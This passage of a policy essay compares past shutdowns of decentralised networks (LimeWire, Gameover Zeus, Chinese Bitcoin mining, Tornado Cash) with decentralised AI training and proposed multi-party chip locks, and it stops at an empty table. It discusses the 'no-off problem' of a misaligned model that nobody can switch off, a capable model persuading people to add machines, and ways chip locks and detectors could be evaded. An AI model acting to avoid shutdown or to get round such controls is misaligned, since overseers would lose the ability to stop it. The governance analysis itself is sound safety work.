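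LimeWire lost for the same reason. MediaPost's *Fewer Web Users Getting Music From P2P Networks* reports that Judge Kimba Wood ordered the shutdown in October 2010, several months after ruling that LimeWire had induced its users to download pirated music.

According to *Music Piracy Down After LimeWire Closure*, surveys by the research company NPD found that 16% of American internet users used a file-sharing service in the last quarter of 2007, 12% in the third quarter of 2010 and 9% in the fourth, when LimeWire closed. The share fell by three percentage points in that final quarter, after falling by an average of about a third of a point a quarter since 2007. The last survey covered 5,549 people, according to TechSpot. If the earlier surveys were about as large, chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The figures may understate the effect, because LimeWire was still available for the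 first few weeks of the fourth quarter.

Few of LimeWire's users seem to have switched to another program straight away. The share of file-sharers who used LimeWire fell from 56% to 32%. Among all internet users, the share who used LimeWire fell from about 6.7% to 2.9%, while the share who used only other programs rose from about 5.3% to 6.1%. The other programs therefore gained perhaps a fifth of the people LimeWire lost. This estimate assumes that the 56% refers to the previous quarter, but MediaPost dates it to a year before the order.

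Complete Music Update's *Did LimeWire's demise result in an instant fall in file-sharing?* (2011) points out that those who gave up could have carried on, because the old software could still be used and an unofficial new version was circulating. Many apparently stopped because they had lost the company that maintained the program. But the order doesn't explain the whole decline since 2007. SiliconANGLE (2011) repeated a claim that the number of music pirates had dropped from 28 million to 16 million in a single year. That drop matches the three-year fall from 16% to 9%, more than half of which came before the order.

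BitTorrent is a published method for downloading a file in pieces from many people at once. Anyone can write a program that uses it, so it doesn't depend on any one company. Its weak points were the websites that listed the available files. Police and courts closed many of these, but other sites took their place. In 2006, Swedish police seized the servers of one listing site, The Pirate Bay, but it was back within days. From 2005, BitTorrent programs could also find one another without a central server, so people could often finish a download after the site that listed it had closed.

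### Police take over a criminal network

Criminals adopted the same design for botnets, which are networks of computers they have infected and control without the owners' knowledge. Early botnets received commands from a central server, which police could seize, so some criminals built peer-to-peer botnets, in which the infected machines pass commands to each other.

Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: P2PWNED*, estimated the size of eleven active botnets of this kind, some with more than a million machines, and tested ways to disrupt them. Every botnet was vulnerable to at least one method. An open network can't check who its members are, so defenders can join it. But some botnets could recover through backup channels, and disrupting those botnets permanently would take several organisations working together.

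A botnet's age was a poor guide to its resilience. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived botnets, yet it would have been fairly easy to disrupt. A network can last for years only because nobody able to stop it has seriously tried, and this may be true of some networks that their supporters call unstoppable.

In late May 2014, the US Justice Department and its partners acted against Gameover Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet that stole banking passwords. The Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware* gives estimates of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, and losses of more than $100 million. The criminals' own infrastructure was in half a dozen countries, according to a Justice Department speech. Police from eleven other countries took part, along with the European Cybercrime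 Centre and more than a dozen companies.

A federal court allowed the investigators to redirect the infected computers' requests for instructions to substitute servers, which cut them off from the criminals' orders. If only one country had acted, the criminals could have used servers in the others to regain control. Several weeks later, the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute servers, and that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31%. The department was describing its own success, but it gave these results in a formal report to the court.

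The police had in effect taken over the network to stop it. More than two thirds of the machines were still infected, but they now contacted a court-approved server. The machines' owners had never agreed to join the network, so they had no reason to resist. A network of willing members, such as Tor's volunteers, would be harder to take over this way.

The botnet's operators were also harder to reach than their machines. Prosecutors charged an alleged administrator who lived in Russia. eWeek's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker* quotes Brett Stone-Gross, one of Rossow's co-authors, warning that nothing prevented the criminals from building a new botnet from scratch.

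### China bans Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners had a strong financial reason to resist a shutdown, because they owned expensive machines that could earn money anywhere with cheap electricity. China had about half of the world's mining power before its ban, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*.

The crackdown began in May 2021. By 27 June, miners worldwide were making only about 57 quintillion guesses a second, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). On 21 December they were making 194 quintillion, almost as many as before the ban, and in February 2022 they reached a record of 248 quintillion. Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment kept the network running in the meantime.

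The June figure is less than a third of the December one, a larger fall than losing half of the miners would explain. But it is a one-day estimate based on how fast miners found blocks, so bad luck probably exaggerated the low.

Much of the lost mining power reappeared in the United States and Kazakhstan. American miners made 26 quintillion guesses a second in June 2021, 43 quintillion in August and 71 quintillion the following January. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, since American mining was already growing faster than mining elsewhere before the ban. Kazakhstan's share of the world total rose from 7.3% in May to 18.1% in August, according to TRT World's *China remerges as major bitcoin mining hub despite ban*.

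Repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners in Kazakhstan to stop for a time, and the government raised their taxes and pursued unregistered miners. By January 2022 the country's share was down to 13.2%. Russia's reported mining power fell by about a third between August and January, even though the country has plenty of energy and is close to China. The Cambridge researchers suggest that the Russian central bank's campaign to outlaw mining deterred miners. Those who could choose between countries seem to have avoided the ones that might ban them next.

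Many Chinese miners never left the country. China's reported mining power was almost zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to about 30 quintillion guesses a second in September, or 22% of the world total. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that miners had kept working in secret, routing their connections through other countries to hide their location, and stopped hiding it once they felt safer. Others avoided detection by the authorities by using electricity from outside the public grid and spreading machines over many small sites.

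The same trick makes the Cambridge figures less reliable, because they are based on where miners' connections appear to come from. They showed about 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, though the researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country. If Chinese miners were posing as foreigners in July and August, the figures for some other countries were too high in those months, and the move abroad was smaller than it looked. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also says the data come from a few mining pools that together have only 32% to 38% of all mining power.

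The South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reports that China had a 14% share of Bitcoin mining at the end of October 2025, helped by cheap electricity and a boom in data-centre building. If the Chinese government wanted less mining on its own territory, the ban largely worked, but it weakened Bitcoin for only about half a year.

### Sanctions on a program that nobody could change

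In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash that made it illegal for Americans to deal with the service. Tornado Cash is a mixing service: a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pools many people's deposits to hide the link between the account that pays in and the account that takes out. The Treasury had no machines to seize, and the developers could no longer change the contracts after launching them. According to Bitcoinist's *Tornado Cash Legal Fight*, the Treasury's sanctions office accused the service of failing to keep out money launderers, including hackers linked to North Korea who had moved $455 million through it.

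The contracts kept running, but some of the companies that help assemble Ethereum's blocks began to leave out transactions with them. Many validators get their blocks from specialists called builders, through go-betweens called relays, and several relays promised to follow the sanctions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that, of the blocks validators got this way rather than building themselves, more than 80% at first came from relays that had made this promise. Only 0.21% of the blocks from one of them, Flashbots, contained a sanctioned transaction, compared with more than 14% of those from a relay called Manifold.

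Sanctioned transactions still got through, with a short delay. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) measured a median wait of 14.93 seconds, against 8.87 seconds for ordinary ones. A transaction needs to be included in only one block, and Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds. If four in five blocks leave a transaction out, it has about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of getting in within four blocks, or 48 seconds. If 99 in 100 left it out, it would still have a 50% chance of getting in within 14 minutes.

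To keep these transactions out completely, a majority of validators would have had to reject any block that contained one, including blocks made by others. The validators never imposed such a freeze. Even the relays that tried to comply all let some sanctioned transactions through, and none adapted promptly when the Treasury updated its list on 8 November 2022.

The sanctions had much more effect on the people who used Tornado Cash. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Polygon from January 2020 to June 2025. Use fell sharply after August 2022, and the pools for the largest deposits emptied first. Use did not recover after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A mixing service hides each user among the others, so every person who leaves makes it less useful to those who stay. But the data end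 only three months after the sanctions were lifted, which left little time for people to regain confidence, and one of the developers was still awaiting trial.

The Treasury gave way after losing in court. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the sanctions office had exceeded its authority by sanctioning smart contracts that nobody could change, rather than a person or organisation. By giving up control, the developers had made the contracts impossible to switch off and, as it turned out, had also put them outside this particular law.

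It did not protect the developers. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and in May 2024 a court convicted him of laundering $2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. In the United States, a jury convicted his colleague Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions.

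Storm remains free on $2 million bail, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. He has asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to overturn the conviction, and prosecutors want to retry him on the two unresolved charges, which carry up to 20 years each. They asked for a trial in October 2026, but Failla set it for 26 April 2027 because she had not yet ruled on Storm's request, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash*.

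At a hearing in April 2026, Failla asked a prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. He said it wasn't, but suggested that maintaining it could be. Storm's lawyers rely on a Supreme Court ruling from March 2026, which held that an internet provider isn't liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely for knowing about it. The provider must have intended the infringement, as Grokster did when it encouraged its users to infringe. Prosecutors reply that Storm did far more than write code, since he kept updating the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it.

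Prosecutors have a reasonable point about the fees. But if the law punishes maintenance and not creation, the safest course for a developer is to publish a program and then stop maintaining it. That could lead to more programs that nobody can repair or stop. The Justice Department seems unsure of its position. One of its officials, Matthew Galeotti, said after the verdict that the department would no longer authorise new prosecutions over truly decentralised services, while its New York office continued to pursue Storm.

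### When activity moves elsewhere

| Target | What the authorities reached | What they could not reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster, 2001 | The company and its index | Songs on users' computers | Service closed |
| LimeWire, 2010 | The company | Copies of the program | A quarter fewer file-sharers in three months |
| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | Servers and connections in many countries | The alleged administrator in Russia | Nearly all active machines out of the criminals' control |
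| Bitcoin mining, 2021 | Sites and power supply in China | Machines abroad or in hiding | World total nearly restored in six months |
| Tornado Cash, 2022 | Developers, and companies that assemble blocks | The smart contracts | Much less use, but transactions only briefly delayed |

One country could close LimeWire because the company was based there and most of its users didn't look for a substitute. China also acted alone when it drove out its Bitcoin miners, but they could sell their machines or ship them abroad, and other countries with electricity to offer competed for them. The criminals behind Gameover Zeus had nowhere to go for a time because the countries that mattered acted together. If one government banned AI training by itself, other countries would probably compete for the business, as they did for the miners. Getting countries to act together would be harder than it was against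 Gameover Zeus, because AI companies pay taxes and the people behind Gameover Zeus were stealing from bank accounts.

AI chips are harder to split among small sites than Bitcoin machines. Each Bitcoin machine can work on the puzzle by itself, so Chinese miners could break up a large site into many small ones. Chips that train a large model together normally have to exchange data constantly, which ties them to large sites. A willing host government could therefore find them much more reliably than China could find its remaining miners.

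The authorities also had an easier goal in some of these cases than they would have with a dangerous AI system. The record companies gained a lot when a quarter of file-sharers stopped, and the Treasury made laundering harder by driving away honest users among whom criminals could hide. But driving away most users of a dangerous AI model might achieve little if one determined group kept running it. China's ban is the closest comparison, and a substantial minority carried on despite it.

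The location of the chips would matter as much as the number of custodians. One government could seize all the chips if they were in the same building, but not if the custodians divided them among three countries. However, with the chips divided, a government that had good reason to shut down the whole system would need the other two to agree, and the machines could keep running while they negotiated.

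## Training AI on networks that nobody can switch off

Some developers now train AI models on chips that belong to many separate owners and exchange data over the internet. Supporters hope this will keep a few companies from controlling AI, but even some of them worry that nobody could switch off a dangerous model trained this way. In both cases they assume that nobody is in charge of these networks, which is only partly true so far because the largest training run depended on one company's software and another's storage.

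### How distant chips can train one model

Training makes small adjustments to a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, after each batch of text. In the simplest arrangement for a large run, every group of chips has a full copy of the model, works through its own share of the batch and calculates how its copy should change. The groups then average their changes before any of them starts the next batch, so that the copies stay identical.

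Special cables make this exchange very fast inside a data centre, but over the internet it can be too slow to be practical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with a typical home connection, one exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

Low-communication methods let each group work alone for many batches and then exchange only the total change. DiLoCo, one of the best known, uses one rule to adjust each copy and another to apply the averaged changes to the shared model. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes four seconds and an exchange takes 60. If the groups exchange after every batch, their chips work 6.25% of the time. If they wait for 500 batches, or about 33 minutes, the chips work more than 97% of the time.

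The copies diverge while they train separately, which lowers the model's quality somewhat. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 groups, a run would need six times as much compute as a centralised one.

Developers can also shrink each update. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run by the company Covenant AI in which participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. Out of every 4,096 numbers, they sent only the 64 with the largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That takes 896 bits, while sending all 4,096 as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take 131,072, or 146 times as many. Participants saved most of what they left out and added it to their next update, so small changes still counted eventually.

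The model has 72 billion parameters, so a full update would be 288 gigabytes. Each participant sent one update of about 2 gigabytes instead of 30 full updates totaling about 8,600 gigabytes, which reduced the data sent by a factor of roughly 4,400.

Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of work, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. These figures are hard to reconcile, because each of the 20 participants had to download 19 updates, which would take about ten minutes at that speed. The connections may have been faster than reported. But even with ten-minute exchanges, the chips would have been working more than half the time.

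Large companies can use the same methods to connect their own sites. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, and reserve "decentralised" for runs that use a community's machines and have no central coordinator. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. One local government would struggle to stop such a run, but a company that owned all the sites could easily stop it.

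### The largest runs so far

In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues found decentralised training runs for models of about 10 billion parameters. The table lists the main runs that have trained a model from scratch.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Participants | Could anyone join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, by Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of chips at once | No |
| Consilience, by Nous Research | From 2025 | 40 billion | — | No |
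| Covenant-72B, by Covenant AI | Reported March 2026 | 72 billion | At least 70 in total, up to 20 per round | Yes, with suitable chips |
| Pluralis | June 2026 | 8 billion | Thousands of chips | — |

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, according to the usual estimate, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training text and by six. Epoch AI put the largest earlier runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what xAI used for its model Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so it didn't narrow the gap with frontier companies, which have probably used more compute in their own runs since Grok 4.

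The compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculated that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but it doubted that the trends would continue. Growth already seems to have slowed. Compute increased about eightfold in the 15 months between the reports on INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, which is about fivefold a year and no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but later runs in 2026 were smaller. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that Pluralis trained its 8-billion-parameter model on hardware ranging from high-end chips to gaming equipment. In September, a project called Chutes announced a run of the same size that cost $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed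 AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026).

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text. This is good evidence that the method works, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show that Covenant-72B is close to the best current models.

Decentralised networks may be better suited to the later stage of training, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the best attempts. Participants can generate attempts separately and send back only text and scores. More than 800 machines did this for INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to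 INTELLECT-2, in a centralised setting.

A training run can also be open without being decentralised. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) describes a project that publishes its code and training logs as the run proceeds. One foundation donated the compute, and whoever operates those chips can presumably stop the run. Only 23 billion of the model's parameters are active at a time, so the planned run needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still five times as many as Covenant-72B needed.

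### Could these networks reach the frontier?

The researcher Ege Erdil thinks the internet is too slow and unreliable for training a frontier model on ordinary computers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The article describes training across many small data centres as more promising. Covenant-72B was closer to that arrangement, because its organisers expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's expensive B200 chips.

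Epoch AI is more optimistic about training over slow connections and thinks the shortage of chips is the real limit. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is similar to the number used to train GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023.

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024), who works for Pluralis, expects payment to attract far more. Long notes that Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips would. But mining machines can't train AI, and AI chips cost much more per watt. Epoch AI compares costs instead and estimates that $30 billion, the value of Bitcoin's equipment, would buy about one gigawatt of AI data centre, roughly the size of the New Carlisle campus. That would still be enough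 for a frontier training run, but it would require a community as committed as Bitcoin's.

### The "no-off problem"

Kryś and colleagues use "shutdownability" to mean keeping the option to stop a model's training and use in case it is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) or misused. A company that publishes a model's weights, the file of its parameters, can't take them back. But running the model on a large scale still requires many specialised chips, usually in data centres that a government can find. A fully peer-to-peer network could remove this opportunity to intervene as well.

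Long calls this the "no-off problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of his proposal. In his design, participants would each hold part of a model and earn a share in it. The model would keep running as long as the machines still online together held all its parts. To stop it, participants would have to give up their income and withdraw at about the same time, and newcomers would have to refuse to replace them. A capable model might also persuade people to add more machines.

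Long suggests that in an emergency, outsiders could pay to join the network and deliberately send bad updates. This depends on the network checking its participants' work only occasionally. If it could easily check everything, someone might have to cut the communication lines instead. Bad updates would spoil training but wouldn't stop people from using a finished model.

A few participants could stop a model by withdrawing, so Long overstates the problem when he writes that all of them must agree to withdraw. Suppose a model has 100 parts, with each part on three machines. If the three machines with the same part leave, the model stops working, whatever the owners of the other 297 want. Long's design also prevents anyone from assembling a complete copy, so the others might have no way to replace the missing part. The network's owners could reduce this risk by keeping more copies of each part,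 and they would have a commercial reason to do so.

Long's warning deserves some weight because it counts against his own company's plans. He still argues that decentralised training reduces overall risk by preventing a worse concentration of power.

### Would decentralised training spread power?

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) starts from a similar concern, that whoever controls the largest clusters of chips controls frontier AI. BlockTrain divides a model into blocks, so each participant only needs a machine large enough to train one block. Normally, the early layers of a model can't learn until an error signal has passed back through all the later ones. BlockTrain instead trains each block on its own task, which is to recover the correct answer from a scrambled version. Different blocks are trained with different amounts of scrambling,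 and together they turn random noise into text step by step.

In a small test on Wikipedia text, run on a single chip, a three-block model did almost as well as an ordinary one. Its perplexity was 3.89, compared with about 3.74 for the ordinary model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for each next character. A shorter run connected three computers over the public internet and reached about 6.1, which shows that the connections worked but is little evidence of quality at scale. A central coordinator handed out the blocks and averaged the updates. Toth and Oprisa leave security and payments to a separate paper.

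In their simulations, the model kept learning, though less well, when only 22% of updates arrived in time to count, and it stopped learning only when none did. A partial strike by participants might therefore slow this kind of training without stopping it.

Long adds that smaller countries could own part of a frontier model instead of depending on foreign companies, and that public training data would make hidden manipulation harder. Companies might also race less if they gained more by pooling their chips. Kryś and colleagues say people could also let a model learn from their private data without handing that data over to a central company.

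Much of this depends on who ends up with the shares. Long's design gives participants shares in proportion to the compute they contribute, and owners of large data centres can join. The five companies that own most AI compute could therefore acquire most of the shares. Participants could also transfer their shares, so someone could buy control, as Justin Sun did on Steem. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead in any case, partly because they can adopt any useful method the networks develop.

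### Who could stop today's networks?

INTELLECT-1 and Consilience admitted only approved participants, so whoever approved them could also turn them away. Covenant-72B did not require approval, but a program called a validator scored participants' updates and chose up to 20 for each round. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates and the validator accepted 16.9. It tested whether each update improved the model's predictions, especially on the text assigned to that participant, which helped catch people who copied others' work. Some such check is necessary when strangers can join, but whoever runs the validator can exclude participants or reject every update.

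Lidin and colleagues call their count of 70 participants a minimum, because the registered identities could change owners. But one owner could presumably register several identities, as on other networks, so the real number could be lower.

Covenant AI also adjusted the run while it was under way, prolonging one phase of training because fewer participants had joined than it expected and changing another setting when progress slowed. The participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company. If Cloudflare had closed those accounts, the run would have had to pause at least until the participants found another host.

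The payments were another weak point. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards people for contributing to AI projects. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network of "decentralisation theatre". BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports his claim that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves had much more control than the public believed. Covenant AI also said Bittensor had suspended payments to its projects and removed its moderation rights. Nobody had independently confirmed these accusations at the time, and Covenant AI had an interest in blaming its former partner. If they are true, one person could have disrupted a run by cutting off the participants' income.

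Nobody can take back the finished model, because Covenant AI published its weights, including intermediate versions, under a licence that lets anyone use them. Another group could resume training from the last version. The whole model takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a single powerful computer. Any company that publishes a model's weights creates the same problem, even if it trained the model in one building. For now, the difficulty of shutting down AI models comes mainly from publishing weights, since several parties could have stopped the largest decentralised training run while it was in progress.

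Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised training system in July 2025, but Prime Intellect has said it wants to build one. Developers could let participants check one another's work and store updates in many places. The chips might then be the only practical place to intervene, and they would be hard to find. Participants could rent them from different companies, and a network operator would notice little if they exchanged updates infrequently. INTELLECT-1's participants did so only about every 38 minutes. For this kind of reason, Ansari (2026) counts distributed training among the main threats to compute-based rules in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A lock built into a chip would still work wherever the chip was moved.

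## Proposals for AI chips that run only while several parties agree

Nobody has yet built an AI chip that needs signatures from several independent parties to keep running. Some of the parts exist, such as secret keys that Nvidia fixes into its chips at the factory, and engineers have designed others on paper. In January 2025 Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, proposed using such chips to switch off most of the world's AI compute in an emergency.

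### Buterin's weekly signatures

Buterin had been urging people to speed up defensive technologies, such as vaccines and computer security, without giving central authorities more power. Critics concerned with AI safety replied that AI might match people in only three years and far surpass them in another three, which would leave too little time. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) responded that he preferred to make people who use or supply AI legally liable for the harm it does, but would support a "soft pause" on hardware if he became convinced that something stronger was necessary.

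Vitalik Buterin's proposed pause would cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one to two years. Every industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. All three would have to sign, though Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* describes the requirement as "up to three signatures". Buterin accepted a cut of less than 100% to avoid requiring shut-off switches in laptops.

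Ansari writes that the compute used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a 90% cut in total compute would undo about 20 months of growth and a 99% cut about 40 months, if the largest possible training run shrank in proportion.

The same signatures would unlock every chip. A weekly message might contain only "week 14, run", with no serial number, so anyone could copy it to any machine. The three bodies might still try to pass the message secretly to a favoured army or company. To prevent this, Buterin suggested that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them. He considers armed forces the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from ordinary safety laws, so he wanted a switch that couldn't be applied selectively.

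Buterin's switch therefore can't stop particular chips without stopping all the others, so it does little to protect a single data centre from capture. If soldiers seized one, its chips would keep accepting the message that everyone else used, and the three bodies could stop them only by stopping industrial AI compute everywhere. Signatures for individual chips would make it possible to stop only the captured ones, but whoever issued the signatures could also exempt friends and threaten customers one at a time.

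A message that works on every chip is also easy to hoard. If each message allows a week's worth of computing, and a chip accepts any message with a higher number than the last one it used, a chip that had spent 50 weeks in a warehouse could use 50 saved messages to keep computing during a pause. To prevent this, every chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back.

In December 2025, after US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres, Buterin replied that it would be better to build a pause button for use if the risks became more acute, according to Basu in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*. By November 2026 he had moved closer to Sanders. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports a post in which Buterin supported building data centres more slowly. He argued that better algorithms would let today's data centres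 do in four years, or sooner, what bigger ones could do in two, and that people could use the extra time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. As Frances reports it, the post did not mention signatures.

### Locks that the owner can't remove

A signature requirement is useless if the chip's owner can remove the lock that enforces it. Ansari describes a proposal by an engineer, Petrie, to spread thousands of small locks across each chip. Each lock controls an essential circuit and has a usage allowance, like the credit on a prepaid electricity meter. The allowance falls as the chip computes, and a signed licence tops it up. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops and the resulting errors make the chip useless.

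Each of Petrie's locks needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. An owner would have to defeat a great many locks to unlock the chip, but they are spread across its surface with no protective case. Each lock also generates random numbers, presumably so that a licence can answer one particular number and nobody can reuse it. This would solve the problem of saved messages, but it would tie each licence to one lock and give up Buterin's rule that a signature must work on every chip or none.

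A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, instead puts a single lock in a second processor, which sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure and checks every instruction and all the data that enter or leave the AI chip. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, it erases its secrets and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. The second processor could also enforce more detailed rules, such as a limit on the total computation in one training run.

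One enclosure is easier to protect than 10,000 exposed locks, but a single flaw could defeat it. Nobody has published how much the checking would slow the chip. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed FlexHEG, are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and say that strong physical protection could take several years. Their proposal includes licences that all or most of a defined set of governments would have to approve.

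A cheaper option would be to adapt the counters that H100 chips already use to record how much work they do. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, describe a scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. They compare it with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features already in a customer's chip. Applying the RAND scheme to every chip would achieve the 99% cut that Buterin had in mind. However, Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and software can access them, so Ansari considers adapting them the weakest option against an owner determined to cheat.

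Locks would also need supporting laws and records. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global "Compute Pause Button" that combines technical limits with ways to trace chips and rules about who may use them. According to Ansari, their plan includes a register of chips and production controls like those on medicines. A register would help because a lock achieves little if a factory can secretly make the same chip without one.

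### What exists and what is missing

Ansari's April 2026 paper rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how ready they are. The table lists five of them that custodians might use.

| Method | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Closing a cloud customer's account | Already in wide use |
| Inspecting data centres | Possible now |
| Checking a chip's approximate location | Near-term, using software |
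| Off-switches inside chips | Needs research and development |
| Joint approval of a training run by several parties | Speculative, with no prototype |

Methods that a single company or inspector can carry out are the easiest, and joint control is the furthest from working. Ansari lists several open questions, including who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys, and what happens when one of them doesn't respond. Designers of AI chips could learn from Tor and the larger blockchains, which have had to settle versions of all three.

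Nvidia's H100 already has a few of the necessary features. It checks that its basic software is genuine when it starts, and it can produce a signed report that someone elsewhere can verify. But the secure mode behind these reports doesn't yet work for jobs spread over many chips, and companies train their largest models on hundreds or thousands of chips. Nvidia has said a later generation will extend this mode.

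Checking a chip's location is more practical. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari cites, estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Custodians could then refuse to renew chips moved to another continent.

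Before signing each week, custodians would also need some evidence of what the machines were doing. Software that analyzes power use, network traffic and similar signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't tested it systematically against people who disguise their work. The software also can't determine whether the model being trained is dangerous, so custodians would need inspectors or reports from the developer.

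Aarne and colleagues estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the missing hardware controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies had begun in April 2026, the controls would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. Barnett and colleagues, whom Ansari also cites, rate the readiness of on-chip controls as low and that of inspections as high.

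Even a finished lock might be broken. Intel's SGX, which is supposed to protect software from the owner of the computer it runs on, has had a series of serious flaws. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors check, instead of hardware that nobody can break. Such hardware may deter a government that doesn't want to be caught cheating. It would be less useful in an emergency, because a broken seal doesn't stop the chip, and the next inspection might be months away.

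### Seven custodians and five signatures

If seven custodians shared a data centre whose chips needed five signatures a week, and the locks worked, the k-of-n rule would let any five run the chips against the wishes of the other two. Any three could stop the chips by not signing. An attacker would need the signatures as well as the machines, because someone who seized only the building could use the chips only until that week's permission ran out.

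If an attacker has a 10% chance of bribing, blackmailing or hacking each of seven custodians, and success with one doesn't make the others any easier, the chance of compromising at least five is about 0.018%, or one in 5,700. There are 21 ways to choose five custodians out of seven, so the chance of compromising exactly five is 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9², or 0.017%. The much smaller chances of compromising six or seven make up the rest. If the data centre had a single owner who was equally easy to compromise, the chance would be one in ten.

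Accidental stops are much more likely. If each custodian independently fails to sign one week in ten, at least three of them miss the same week 2.6% of the time. The chance of at least one accidental stop in a year is then 1 − 0.9743⁵², or about 74%. A custodian with a duty officer and spare keys should miss fewer weeks. If each custodian missed only one week in a hundred, the chance of a stop during the year would fall to about 0.2%.

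Suppose one operator acquires three of the seven shares, perhaps under three different names. The operator can then stop the chips on its own, because the other four custodians can't produce five signatures. To run the chips, it needs only two of those four. An outside attacker who compromises the operator also needs only two more custodians, so the chance of capture rises from 0.02% to 0.5%, about 30 times as much. If the operator is the attacker, the chance is 5.2%.

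| Arrangement | Chance of capture | Accidental stop within a year, if parties miss 10% of weeks | The same, if they miss 1% of weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
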